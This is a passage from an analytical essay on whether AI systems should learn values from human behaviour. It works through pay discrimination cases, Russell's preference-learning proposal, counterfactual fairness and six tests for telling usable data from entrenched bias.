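The floor would prevent some abuses in the retailer's pay system, but it doesn't settle whether shop staff should earn £11 or £12.

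| Requirement | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A wage too low to fill the shop jobs | Whether the aim is cheap staffing or fair pay |
| Accuracy | Claiming that the assessor scored warehouse work higher | How much each kind of skill or effort should count |
| Honesty | Giving staff a false reason for the gap | Whether the true reason is good enough |
| Lawfulness | Paying women less because they are women | Whether the market can justify the gap |

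Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine how to measure competence, and they treat disagreement over contested goals as legitimate. A system could therefore meet their standard by filling the shop jobs as cheaply as possible.

Lawfulness looks more promising, but courts disagree about what is lawful here. A system required to follow local law could recommend basing offers on past salaries in Wisconsin, which is in the Seventh Circuit, but could not rely on them in California. In Britain, its assessment of Next's basic pay would have changed in September 2026, although the jobs and wages had not. Following local law is a sensible way to keep an employer out of court, but it doesn't show which judges were right about fairness.

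Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules should apply predictably and impersonally, and they don't claim that every statute is just. For example, a system should not help anyone pay bribes or fabricate evidence. But Fresno County's rule of adding 5% to every recruit's last salary met both conditions and still produced a pay gap that the county could not justify in court.

They would probably treat the dispute over market pay as a reasonable disagreement and have a system present the competing views. That would suit a system that gives advice, but payroll software has to produce a number.

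The floor also offers little protection where the law is unfair. Before 1963, employers in many US states could generally pay women less for the same work. A system could have recommended this openly without breaking any of the floor's requirements. Kazeev and Phan would let systems refuse harmful but lawful requests, but the floor doesn't specify which harms count. They object to systems that reproduce misogyny, yet they write that views on gender roles have no external benchmark. To rule out misogyny in general, they would need to add a principle of equal treatment.

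### The case for behavior

A defender of learning from behavior can point out weaknesses in all these alternatives. One is that what people say about their values is often unreliable. Kim and colleagues argue against imitation by citing research showing that people rationalize their conduct and think themselves more ethical than others, but this research is at least as good an argument against asking people what they value. An employer may sincerely believe that it treats applicants equally, but researchers discovered otherwise by sending out résumés and counting callbacks.

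What people say, however, sometimes seems a better guide to their values than what they do. Kazeev and Phan note that people say they want accurate information but spread falsehoods online faster than the truth, and that they reward AI systems for agreeing with them.

Principles may also carry their designers' biases. Kim and colleagues report that professional ethicists' judgments about particular cases are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. Kim and colleagues try to avoid this by deriving principles from logic, but someone still has to choose the principles and describe the cases. In Washington State, the points a consultant chose for each criterion helped determine which jobs were judged undervalued. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a model that consistently favors rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the norms of particular professions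 or institutions. Those norms may be defensible, but calling them unbiased would make one outlook the neutral standard. Records of what millions of people do have their own biases, but at least those biases don't come from a single design team.

Overriding people's choices can be paternalistic too. Many women may prefer shop work for its hours, and few of Next's shop staff took up its offers of warehouse jobs. A designer who assumed that unfair constraints explained all such choices could steer women toward work they dislike.

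The best argument for aiming at human behavior is that it includes much more than wages. Next's shop staff accepted their pay, but thousands of them also sued over it. Employees have protested and gone on strike, and legislators have passed equal pay laws. In his talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, observes that most writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". On this view, the mistake is to learn only from the payroll, because a machine that learned from all of this would find objections to the pay gap as well as the gap itself.

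This is a good reason to use more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't determine how much each should count. A retailer that pays 1,000 people every week makes 520,000 payments in ten years and may face one lawsuit over equal pay. The lawsuit would have almost no effect on a system that gave each record the same weight.

People also need some power before they can protest. Jayamma, the brick carrier in Kerala, may have kept quiet because she would have lost her job, so the people treated worst may leave the fewest complaints. Russell himself warns that books are biased evidence because they mostly describe kings, princes and "elite white male people doing stuff".

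Laws and protests can defend injustice as well. The state laws that barred women from night work helped create Corning's pay gap, and the Pennsylvania convention's vote was human behavior too. Counting laws, votes and protests would not show that the Equal Pay Act corrected an injustice while the ban on night work contributed to one. As Neuman argues, popular support for a discriminatory policy doesn't make it just.

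A defender can rightly reply that people work out their standards of justice by arguing with one another, and that arguing is also behavior. A machine could learn a lot from those arguments, but to learn which conclusion is right, it would have to assess the reasons people gave rather than count how many people repeated them.

### Evidence rather than a pattern to copy

Russell has a different answer to the charge that machines will learn our bad habits. He wants a machine's only objective to be the satisfaction of human preferences about how people's lives should go. The machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them mainly by observing people's choices, which it doesn't have to copy. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the machine should help him send them to school without learning to take bribes itself. It also shouldn't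 infer from a losing move by the Go champion Lee Sedol that he wanted to lose the game.

If a manager falsely believed that women are less skilled, a pay system of this kind would treat the belief as a mistake and help him find skilled staff. It would also consider what shop workers want, because Russell says a machine must respect everyone's preferences, not only its user's. This answers the objection that no "ought" follows from an "is", because the "ought" comes from Russell's instruction to satisfy preferences, and behavior only provides facts about those preferences. His machine is therefore closer to Kim and colleagues' hybrid than to pure imitation.

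But the instruction needs as much justification as any other principle. Neuman accepts that preferences are evidence of what a machine should do, but denies that they are the "final standard", because misinformation or oppression may have shaped them. Russell holds that the machine's only purpose is to satisfy preferences, so if a woman has come to want no more than £11, a machine that correctly inferred this would have no reason to raise her pay for her sake.

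The machine also has to work out which choices are mistakes. Russell says this requires a very complicated model of how people think, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone isn't enough to infer one. Someone would have to decide in advance whether to treat prejudice as an error or as something the manager wants.

If the manager does want it, Russell's machine has to weigh that preference against other people's. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reports Russell's view that "putting in values" is a mistake because they are so hard to get right. Russell would have machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, and he mentions adding up everyone's utility as a simple way to handle conflicts. Suppose a shop assistant would lose 50 units of utility if she lost her job, and 60 customers would each gain one unit if they didn't have to deal with a woman. A machine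 that maximized total utility would replace her with a man.

Russell does not accept every result of this kind. He told Gardels that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief, however deeply held, that requires killing them. That limit resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences and doesn't come from adding up utility. Once Russell allows a right to life to override preferences, he needs a reason not to let a right to equal treatment do the same. The distinction between evidence and imitation therefore solves the problem of copying bad behavior but doesn't settle which preferences should count.

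Russell's machine would also let people switch it off, and would learn from this that it had done something wrong. In a workplace, though, the manager usually controls the switch. If the machine raised shop pay to £12 and the manager turned it off, it would learn that he objected. The shop staff might object just as strongly to pay staying at £11, but they couldn't turn the machine off.

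## Which tests separate usable data from entrenched bias?

Even if a machine treats people's choices only as evidence, as Russell proposes, someone has to decide which choices are good evidence. The disputes over pay, police searches and clicks suggest six tests that a designer could apply to a record before training a system on it.

| Test | The data are usable if | What the designer has to know | Can a learner find out? |
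|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The pattern would exist even without past injustice | How the pattern arose | Rarely |
| Reason | The choosers had a real reason unconnected to group membership | Their motives | Partly, from experiments |
| Outcome | They predict a fairly measured result instead of copying a past decision | Whether the measurement is fair | Only with other measurements |
| Reflection | The choosers would endorse their choices on informed reflection | What they would think | Partly, by asking them |
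| Justification | Someone could justify the pattern to the people it disadvantages | Which justifications are good | Not from data alone |
| Persistence | Acting on them would not help keep an unfair pattern going | The effects of acting | Sometimes, from trials and simulations |

### Imagining a different history

The best-known mathematical relative of the origin test comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017). In *Counterfactual Fairness*, they define a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

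P(Ŷ[a] = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ[a′] = y | x, a)

Here a is the person's actual group and x is everything else on record about them. Ŷ[a] is the system's prediction, and Ŷ[a′] is the prediction it would make if the same person belonged to group a′. For every value y, the two predictions must have the same probability of equaling y.

Changing a person's group also changes whatever depends on it. The retailer Next pays men and women in its shops the same rate, so changing only the sex on a sales consultant's record would not affect her wage. But if she had been a man, she might have worked in the warehouse and earned more. To account for this, a designer needs a model of what causes what, and uses it to estimate the background factors behind a person's record, change the group and recalculate the rest of the record.

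In the simplest such model, a wage is the average for the worker's group plus a personal remainder. If men average £12 and women £11, a man earning £12.40 and a woman earning £11.40 both have a remainder of 40p. A system that uses only the remainders will treat them alike.

This method may require a system to use group membership. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If the insurer also includes race in its model, it can separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

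Kusner and colleagues tested two versions of their method on data about 21,790 American law students. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was about 5% higher in one version and 6% higher in the other than in a model that used all the data, including race and sex. But they believed that the grades were biased too, so some of the added error may have come from reproducing less of that bias.

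Usable data is hard to find because, as Kusner and colleagues concede, race or sex influences nearly every recorded fact in many problems. In the law school data, they thought race and sex influenced both entrance scores and college grades, so they had to assume a hidden factor, such as knowledge, that neither influenced. They also acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments, because infinitely many causal models fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner had the same problem, since many combinations of rewards and planners fit the same behavior.

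*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must choose which alternative world to compare with the real one. It might be a world where a woman grew up as a boy and may have had different schooling, or one where only the name on her application is different.

Counterfactual fairness is also stricter than the origin test, because it rules out every effect of group membership, including effects that injustice didn't cause. If some women prefer shop work for its hours, subtracting the average pay gap removes the effect of that preference too. Kusner and colleagues mention variants in which only some causal paths count as unfair, but the designer still has to choose which ones.

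*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to the much simpler rule that each prediction be equally common in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. In the wage example, at least, counterfactual fairness and the simpler rule coincide if the remainders have the same distribution for men and women. The elaborate calculation about history then has the same effect as assuming that men and women are equally good.

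### Two assumptions about measurement

The outcome test does not require a history of the pattern. A system that predicts how well people do a job may be usable even if prejudiced managers hired them, as long as someone measured their work fairly. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why that condition is hard to check. They distinguish the quality an employer cares about, such as knowledge of the job, from what it can observe, such as years of experience. They then describe two assumptions about how these are related:

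- "What you see is what you get": observations closely mirror real differences between people.
- "We're all equal": the groups hardly differ in the quality that matters, so a large gap in the observations comes from how people were observed.

Suppose supervisors in a warehouse rate men at 70 on average and women at 65. If the ratings are accurate, a system that adds five points to every woman's rating is unfair to men, but if men and women perform equally well on average, a system that leaves the ratings alone is unfair to women. The ratings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which system is unfair.

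Friedler and colleagues proved that a system can guarantee similar treatment for similar people if the data measure people accurately. But the guarantee covers only graded decisions, such as wages, because any yes-or-no cutoff separates some people who are nearly identical. If the measurements distort one group more than another, no system can guarantee similar treatment. A designer who assumes that the groups are equal can avoid discriminating between them by giving them similar results overall. But if the groups actually differ, the better-qualified group will get worse decisions than it deserves.

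*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the true quantity usually cannot be measured. For example, police may arrest one group more often for the same crimes, and nobody has a full record of who reoffended. A second measurement sometimes helps reveal the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results to show that health spending understated Black patients' illness, but a learner with only the spending data could not have discovered this.

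Friedler and colleagues also allow for a moral version of "we're all equal". On this view, the groups may really differ, but only because of circumstances outside people's control, such as bad schools, so a decision-maker should treat them as equal. Drawing on the economist John Roemer, they suggest that people disagree partly about when in life opportunities should be equalized, which better measurement can't settle. For example, a college might ignore differences that an employer of surgeons could not.

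### Preserving or transforming the status quo

Designers often check a system with a fairness measure, a statistic that compares its treatment of different groups. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) calls a measure bias preserving if a system that copies its labels perfectly always satisfies it, and bias transforming if such a system can fail it.

Suppose managers hired 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 equally good female applicants, and a system reproduces every decision. The system passes equalized odds, a common measure that compares men and women separately among the applicants managers hired and among those they rejected. Within each group, the system must select the same share of men and women, and it does, because it selects everyone who was hired and nobody who was rejected. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection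 rates overall, because it selects 60% of men and 30% of women. Wachter and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review were, like equalized odds, bias preserving.

Wachter and colleagues give an example from 2020, when England canceled school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator used an algorithm that adjusted predicted grades to match each school's past results. Strong students at schools with weak results got lower grades than they deserved, and this disproportionately affected ethnic minorities. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm reproduced the past, as its designers intended.

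For decisions about people, they recommend bias-transforming measures. They argue that European Union law aims to change unequal conditions, and that an organization using a bias-preserving measure may have to justify the bias it keeps. *Privilege Scores* (2025) describes the disagreement as being about whether the status quo is neutral, and counts Kusner and colleagues' method among those that assume it isn't. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search engines, deliberately takes a bias-preserving approach because it aims for results that reflect the real world without adding new bias.

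*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) holds that the choice ultimately depends on a society's values. It also depends on what the labels record. A hospital may want to preserve labels that record laboratory-confirmed illnesses, for example. Wachter and colleagues' classification identifies measures that assume the labels are sound, but a designer still has to judge whether that assumption is justified.

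### Reasons and second thoughts

Courts in equal pay cases often rely on the reason test. Mr Justice Bourne accepted Next's basic pay because recruitment explained it and sex did not. Researchers can gather evidence about reasons by swapping the names on résumés, and, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether a hiring program's decision changes. But this evidence concerns only the current decision-maker. An honest employer passes the test even if the market wage it pays is low because other employers excluded women from better jobs.

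Harsanyi's idea of true preferences, the ones people would have if they were informed and thinking carefully, is a good statement of the reflection test. A designer can approximate these preferences by asking people to reconsider their choices. An example in Stanford's textbook chapter shows the test's main weakness. A system that assists with peer review learns that one reviewer tends to be harsh, and its designers must choose between helping him be consistently harsh and nudging him toward constructive criticism. If he reflects and stands by his harshness, it passes the test, even though it harms the people whose papers he reviews and nobody has consulted them. A manager's wish to keep women out of his warehouse also passes if he has thought about it carefully and still holds it.

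### Answering the people who lose

The justification test does consider the people whom a practice disadvantages. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known account of this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), arguing, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Applying this to the Next case means comparing the shop worker's objection to earning 38p an hour less with the objections that owners, customers and warehouse staff would have to raising her pay.

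Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, borrows from Scanlon's later work the idea that "merit" means whatever qualities serve the purpose that justifies an inequality. If Next pays warehouse staff more to fill jobs there, willingness to work in the warehouse is a merit. The same purpose can't justify cutting an hour from the shop staff's night premium, because the cut didn't help fill any warehouse job. Fresno County could have justified paying more to better math consultants, but a high previous salary would then count as merit only if it reflected ability.

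In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a disadvantage isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just, and that justice concerns individuals rather than group averages. This is a good reason to look beyond the average pay gap, since some shop workers may be better off than some warehouse workers. But his argument would excuse the gap only if the overall distribution were just, and pay records can't show that.

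It is harder to decide what counts as a reasonable objection. The 2024 tribunal and Bourne considered the same shortage and gap, and reached opposite conclusions about whether Next had justified its basic pay. As with laws and protests, a learner could not settle this by counting objections, because it would need a standard of fairness that the records don't provide.

### Accurate data that make things worse

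Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data wrong, such as a sexist manager's performance reviews, from injustice that changes the facts the data record. In one of her examples, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge Amy more, adding a financial loss to the harm of the abuse.

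Hellman says that someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for doing something that deepens or prolongs the harm. An employer does this if it rejects an applicant for lacking skills that her unjustly underfunded school failed to teach her, even if it cares only about those skills.

In Hellman's view, compounding an injustice always counts against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. She thinks the insurer should not charge Amy extra. In hiring, she accepts that her principle may help only applicants whose skills are slightly below their competitors'. She notes that an insurer acting alone could lose customers to less scrupulous rivals, so changing the practice may require a law.

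The idea has a legal precedent. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman revives the reasoning of a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court prohibited a company's seniority system because it carried past discrimination into the present. The system effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

Switching to different data may not help. A lender might stop relying on income because discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay, and use credit history, health and marital status instead. Hellman argues that discrimination has probably affected these too.

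Applying Hellman's principle requires knowledge of the past as well as the future. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, she proposes that courts ask why sex predicts a trait and presume against using sex as a predictor if past injustice is the likely reason. She says a decision-maker should act on the best evidence available, and the less likely the injustice, the weaker the reason against the decision.

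Eidelson would leave history out of the test. He argues that inequality along lines of race or sex does special damage, for example by creating stereotypes that then come true, and that it would do the same damage even if no past injustice had caused it. Minimum height requirements for prison guards show how the two views differ. No earlier wrong made women shorter than men, so the rule compounds no injustice, but it still keeps many women out of the job.

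Eidelson's version fits the persistence test better because it depends only on what will happen next. Under this version, even a system that correctly chooses the people who would perform best can preserve an inequality if disadvantaged people have had fewer chances to learn. Prediction makes this worse in practice because, Eidelson argues, disadvantaged people who would do well tend to have less in common with other high performers, so a system is more likely to overlook them.

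The effects can be hard to forecast. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of them default and lose their homes, the change may increase the inequality that the bank wanted to reduce. Some effects are easy to predict. A rule that copies past pay will carry old pay gaps forward. Others depend on how people react, and the reaction to ban-the-box laws surprised their supporters.

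### Six tests on six records

The table shows how familiar records do on each test if a system copies the behavior in them. The searches are by prejudiced officers in Rambachan and Roth's model. "Probably" marks a judgment based on incomplete evidence.

| Record | Origin | Reason | Outcome | Reflection | Justification | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next's basic pay | Unknown | Passes | Fails | Probably passes | Disputed | Probably fails |
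| Next's night premium | Unknown | Passes | Fails | Probably passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| Prior-salary rule in *Rizo* | Unknown | Passes | Fails | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Police searches | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unknown | Fails | Fails |
| News Feed clicks | Unknown | Unknown | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Pedestrians keeping right | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |

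Every record fails the outcome test, because each one shows what people decided to do. The pedestrian data is usable despite failing, since a wheelchair trained only to avoid collisions would probably learn to keep right anyway. The test is more useful for finding a better label than for sorting these records. A designer could replace searches with contraband found, clicks with users' ratings, and past salaries with a measure of how well consultants teach. The new label can still be biased, as health spending was.

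The origin test is rarely conclusive. Neither the tribunal in the Next case nor the court in *Rizo* settled whether past discrimination had lowered the wages in question. Clicks on posts from one's own group could reflect segregation, shared interests or both. The police searches clearly fail the test only because Rambachan and Roth specified the officers' prejudice in their model.

Data can be worth keeping even when it is known to come from an injustice. In the earlier example, the officers' prejudice made their record of contraband finds more accurate about the disfavored group than unprejudiced searches would have. A designer who rejected all data with an unjust origin would lose that record.

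Only the justification test gives different results for Next's basic pay and its night premium. Next cut the night premium to save money, which is a real reason unconnected to sex, so the decision passes the reason test even though British law doesn't accept saving money as a justification. Next also defended both pay terms through years of litigation, so more reflection would probably not have changed its mind.

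The reflection test is more useful for News Feed, because Facebook ranked posts from American users' own group higher than the users' ratings warranted. This ranking is hard to justify to the friends whose posts appear lower down if the users themselves don't want it. But a rating given in a study is not full reflection.

The persistence test is least certain for Next's basic pay. Copying the shop rate helps keep pay low in jobs that women mostly do, but a warehouse premium could also attract more women to the warehouse and make the two workforces more alike. A wheelchair that copies pedestrians by keeping right also helps that pattern persist, and nobody objects, so a designer has to know that a pattern is unfair before treating its persistence as a problem.

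### Combining the tests

Requiring data to pass every test would leave almost nothing to use. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a mortgage lender that refused all data containing bias might have to do without applicants' income, assets and repayment history. Accepting data that pass any one test is too lenient, because even the prior-salary rule passes the reason test.

Using two tests together can correct the mistakes of using either alone. A court that applied both the reason and persistence tests could accept that Fresno County acted honestly and still stop it from passing on earlier pay gaps. Hellman's principle combines origin with persistence, so an unjust history counts against using data only when that use makes the harm worse. The reflection test can exclude choices that people regret, and the justification test can exclude choices they don't regret but can't defend to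 others.

No combination of these tests can separate usable data from entrenched bias without a judgment about fairness. The origin test requires the designer to know what counts as injustice, the outcome test requires a fair measurement, and the persistence test requires an unfair pattern, so all three depend on something like the justification test. The reason and reflection tests can do without it, but an honest employer in an unjust market, or a sincere bigot, can pass them.

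A designer also needs a policy for cases where it is unknown whether injustice shaped the data. American courts faced this problem with past pay and reached different answers about who has to prove what. Hellman's approach is less all-or-nothing, since the reason against using data gets stronger as it becomes more likely that injustice shaped them. But the designer has to estimate that likelihood from evidence outside the record, such as job evaluations, hiring experiments or the history of an industry.

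### Predicting what will happen and deciding what to aim for

How much a failed test matters depends on how the system uses the data. A retailer can use wage records only to predict how many people will apply at a given wage, or it can make the recorded wages a goal by treating them as what it ought to pay.

Suppose the records show that £11 is enough to fill the shop jobs but warehouse jobs stay empty below £12. Both predictions may be accurate even if £11 is enough only because of past discrimination. If the retailer wants to fill every job as cheaply as possible, it should pay £11 in the shop and £12 in the warehouse, but if it also wants to pay equally for work of equal value, it should pay £12 in both. The predictions are the same for both goals, and more wage data would not show which goal is better.

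An accurate prediction may need to account for prejudice. A retailer that wants to assess its saleswomen fairly has to know how many customers refuse to buy from women, so that it can allow for the lost sales. Eidelson cites an argument by Jon Kleinberg and others that decision-makers who care about which groups benefit should keep the best prediction and change how they use it, for example by setting a different cutoff. Separating the prediction from its use makes the value judgment easier to see, although discrimination law often forbids different cutoffs for different groups.

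The tests therefore matter differently for predictions and goals. The outcome test is essential for predictions because a tainted label can make a prediction false. The origin test matters less for predictions, since Aliyah's lack of skills is real whatever caused it. A goal needs a justification, which greater accuracy can't provide.

But accurate predictions can still do harm. Amy's insurer has chosen to charge people according to risk, even though it could say that it only estimates hers. Similarly, a search engine designed only to describe the world affects whom people notice, which in turn affects the next set of data.

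In Coate and Loury's model, the prediction that fewer women will train stays true because employers use it to decide whom to promote. If they used the same prediction to decide where to subsidize training, more women could afford it, and the prediction would eventually become false.
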